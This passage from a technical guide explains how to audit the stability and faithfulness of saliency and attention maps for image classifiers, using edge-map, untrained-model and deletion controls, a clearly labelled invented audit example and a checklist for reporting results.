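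*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* shows how easily people could mistake an edge detector's output for an explanation. The output closely resembled that of several explanation methods, and sometimes coincided with the features that seemed relevant to the predicted class. Guided Backpropagation and its variants were the most similar to the edge detector by SSIM, and they also failed the weight-randomization check.

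The paper explains the resemblance using a network with a single layer of 3 by 3 filters. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which filter positions around it are active. In a uniform region, the same positions are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the active positions change and the gradient changes with them, which makes the edge visible in the gradient map even if the filter is random. This argument applies to convolutional networks and gradient maps, so attention maps have to be checked separately.

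To run this control on a 14 by 14 attention map, a tester averages the edge strength within each patch to make an edge map, does this before and after adding noise, and scores the two edge maps in the usual way. The tester should also correlate the edge map with the attention map. If that correlation is high, the attention map may show little more than the edges in the input.

### An untrained copy under the same noise

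An untrained copy of the model has the same architecture but random weights. The tester runs it on the same original and noisy images and compares its two maps with each other, rather than with the trained model's map as in the weight-randomization check. If the untrained copy scores 0.97 under noise, the architecture alone is enough to explain the trained model's 0.96, for example through the smoothing in attention rollout.

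The tester should keep the same pairs as for the trained model, since an untrained model's predictions are meaningless, and should average the results over several sets of random weights. A more demanding version trains the copy on shuffled labels. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, such models reached more than 95% accuracy on their training data by memorizing the labels, but did no better than guessing on new data. Running the noise test on such a model would show how stable a map can be when the model has learned nothing useful about the classes.

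The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes randomization checks as a necessary condition that even the simplest explanation method should satisfy. Passing them therefore removes only one reason to doubt a method. Jeanneret and colleagues took the low similarity after randomization as a sign that their map highlights what the model sees, which is a stronger conclusion than the check allows.

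### An edit that changes the prediction

The controls so far detect maps that are stable for the wrong reasons. A tester also needs to check that the map changes when it should. One way is to cover the bird in a photograph with a piece of the background, so that the model no longer predicts "sparrow," and compare the maps before and after. If these two maps are as similar as the maps with and without faint noise, the map probably doesn't respond to the evidence for the prediction.

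Removing the object is a better test than replacing it with another in the same place, because a faithful map could stay where it was after a replacement. The tester should also make an edit of the same size that leaves the prediction unchanged. Without this control, the tester can't rule out that the map moved only because many pixels changed.

For maps that depend on the class, the tester can keep the same image and explain a different class. Trędowicz and colleagues found that, for a version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the map for the predicted class had a correlation of 0.70 with the map for the runner-up and −0.09 with the map for a random class. The two most likely classes may share much of their evidence, so similar maps can be correct. For Layer-CAM, the correlation was about 0.70 in both cases, which is harder to justify. The center map scored 1.00, as it did when they randomized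 the weights.

### Reference values in a published study

Hsu and Yu (2026), in *CSFINet-Based Multimodal MRI Image Segmentation and Survival Prediction*, published reference values next to their scores. They explained a model that outlines brain tumors and tested the maps on 47 patients:

| Measure | Map | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Share of positive scores inside the tumor | 0.882 | 0.109 (the tumor's share of the image) |
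| Deletion area (lower is better) | 0.161 | 0.208 (random order) |
| Insertion area (higher is better) | 0.869 | 0.208 (random order) |

The two random references are equal because removing a random 30% of pixels is the same as restoring a random 70%. The deletion result looks modest because the model's output collapsed quickly whichever pixels were missing, which left even a good map little room to improve on the random reference of 0.208.

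The weight-randomization result is less convincing. Similarity to the original map fell from 0.978 to 0.611 as Hsu and Yu randomized more of the model, whereas it fell to between 0.01 and 0.06 for the methods Trędowicz and colleagues compared. The remaining similarity may come from the scans themselves, and an edge map would help to check this. Hsu and Yu treat all of these measures as plausibility checks and state that they don't establish clinical validity.

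### A constructed audit

All the numbers in this example are invented. A researcher reports "*r* = 0.96, SSIM = 0.97, therefore faithful" for a vision transformer without registers. The map is the class token's attention in the last layer, averaged over heads, on a 14 by 14 grid. An auditor repeats the test with 200 photographs and 20 noise draws for each. The auditor draws the noise uniformly with an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255 and clips the noisy images to the valid range.

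Of the 4,000 pairs, 3,760 (94%) keep their top class and stay in the audit. The other 240 all come from 16 photographs, each of which still has at least one pair left. The auditor averages the scores within each photograph first, so that every photograph counts equally.

**Intervals.** The auditor draws 200 photographs at random with replacement, keeps all their noise draws, and recomputes the averages. Repeating this 10,000 times gives 95% intervals of 0.955 to 0.965 for *r* and 0.965 to 0.975 for SSIM. For *r*<sub>cross</sub>, the auditor must skip pairs of a photograph with its own duplicate, since these would score 1.

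Resampling the pixels of a single pair of enlarged maps with *r* = 0.96 would give an interval of 0.9593 to 0.9607, but this interval doesn't measure how much scores vary between photographs. Resampling photographs would capture that variation, but not the variation between training runs. Hsu and Yu note the same limit for their segmentation and survival results, where they resampled patients.

**Controls.** The auditor averages the untrained results over five sets of random weights. For deletion, the auditor replaces patches with the dataset's mean color.

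| Map | *r* under noise | *r* between images | Corrected score | Deletion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention map | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Fixed center map | 1.00 | 1.00 | undefined | 0.39 |
| Edge map | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.99 | 0.37 |
| Untrained copy | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.40 | not tested |
| Random order | not tested | not tested | not tested | 0.41 |

The uncorrected score of 0.96 is lower than that of every control. Most of it comes from one corner patch, which receives 26% of the attention in every photograph. Without that patch, *r* is 0.60 under noise (interval 0.54 to 0.66) and about 0 between images. By this corrected score, the trained model is better than the untrained copy at keeping what is specific to each image.

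The SSIM of 0.97 has a similar weakness. The researcher computed it from raw weights with a data range of 1, which gives even unrelated maps high scores. Maps of different photographs, for example, score 0.93. After the auditor divides each map by the root mean square of the other 195 weights, SSIM under noise drops to about 0.6.

Covering the main object changes the prediction in 150 photographs. For these photographs, the map after the edit has a correlation of 0.92 with the original map, compared with 0.94 after a background edit of the same size that leaves the prediction unchanged. The corrected scores are 0.20 and 0.40. The map responds to the loss of the object, but so would a map that only marked conspicuous objects.

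**Deletion.** The attention map scores better than a random order by 0.03 (interval 0.01 to 0.05) and better than the center map by 0.01 (interval −0.01 to 0.03). The edge map scores slightly better than the attention map. The patches highlighted by the attention map matter a little more than average, but the center map is about as good at locating patches that matter.

The researcher can claim that, for this model and these photographs, about 60% of the map's image-specific variance remained after adding noise of up to 4 gray levels that didn't change the top class. The audit gives no reason to believe that the attention map describes what the model used better than a fixed blob does, so the researcher should drop the word "faithful".

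### How much a pass counts as evidence

Even a clean pass is weak evidence if unfaithful maps usually pass as well. Bayes' theorem gives the size of the effect:

$$\frac{P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{pass})}{P(\text{unfaithful} \mid \text{pass})} = \frac{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{faithful})}{P(\text{pass} \mid \text{unfaithful})} \times \frac{P(\text{faithful})}{P(\text{unfaithful})}$$

Suppose that 95% of faithful maps and 90% of unfaithful ones pass. A pass multiplies the odds that a map is faithful by 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06, which raises a 50% probability to 51.4%. A failure changes the probability more, because it multiplies the odds by 0.05/0.10, which lowers 50% to 33%.

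Repeating the test at other radii adds little. Even if ten passes were independent, together they would multiply the odds that a map is faithful by only 1.7. They aren't independent, because a sink patch that makes a map pass one test will probably make it pass the others. A single test that 80% of faithful maps and 20% of unfaithful ones pass would multiply the odds by 4. All these pass rates are illustrative. Measuring real ones would require models for which the correct explanation is known, such as models built to rely on a planted cue.

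### Wording the claim

*Reliability-Audited Explainable AI for Multi-Class Skin-Lesion Triage Under Cross-Device Domain Shift* is a good example of how to limit a claim. It reports average stability scores of 0.751, 0.744 and 0.708 on three datasets, with 16 images from each, and states that the scores "quantify perturbation stability only." It also leaves them out of the rule for choosing which cases go to a specialist.

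In two of the three datasets, the misclassified example had a more stable explanation than the correctly classified one. In one of these, the model classified a melanoma as an ordinary mole with a confidence of 0.906, and the explanation's stability score was 0.899. The explanation for a correctly classified lesion from the same dataset scored 0.677.

The paper describes the stability of both its explanation methods as high. Although this claim is only about robustness, the results without the rescaling don't support it for Grad-CAM++, whose average Spearman correlations are only 0.08 to 0.33, compared with 0.64 to 0.78 for integrated gradients.

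### Which claims the test supports

| Claim | Does a high score under random noise support it? |
|---|---|
| The map usually changes little under this noise | Yes, for the model, images and radius tested |
| What is specific to each image survives the noise | Only if the score is well above the one for different images |
| No small change could overturn the map | No; this needs a certified bound |
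| The map depends on what the model learned | No; this needs randomized weights |
| The highlighted patches matter to the prediction | No; this needs a deletion test with random and center baselines |
| The map shows the medically relevant region | No; this needs expert outlines, and even then it is a claim about plausibility |
| The prediction is correct | No |

Besides the details of the map itself, anyone who publishes a stability score should state:

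- the norm, radius and distribution of the noise, where the code added it, and how clipping changed it
- the number of images, draws and random seeds
- the retention rate, the rule for keeping pairs, and the scores of the pairs that changed class
- the size of the maps when scored, any scaling, and the data range, window and software for SSIM
- the number of pairs with an undefined correlation and how the average treats them
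- intervals from resampling images, or patients if some have several images
- the average score between maps of different images, and the corrected score
- the scores of a center map, an edge map and an untrained copy
- how far the map moved after an edit that changed the prediction, and after one of the same size that didn't
- a deletion result with its filler and baselines, if the word "faithful" appears anywhere
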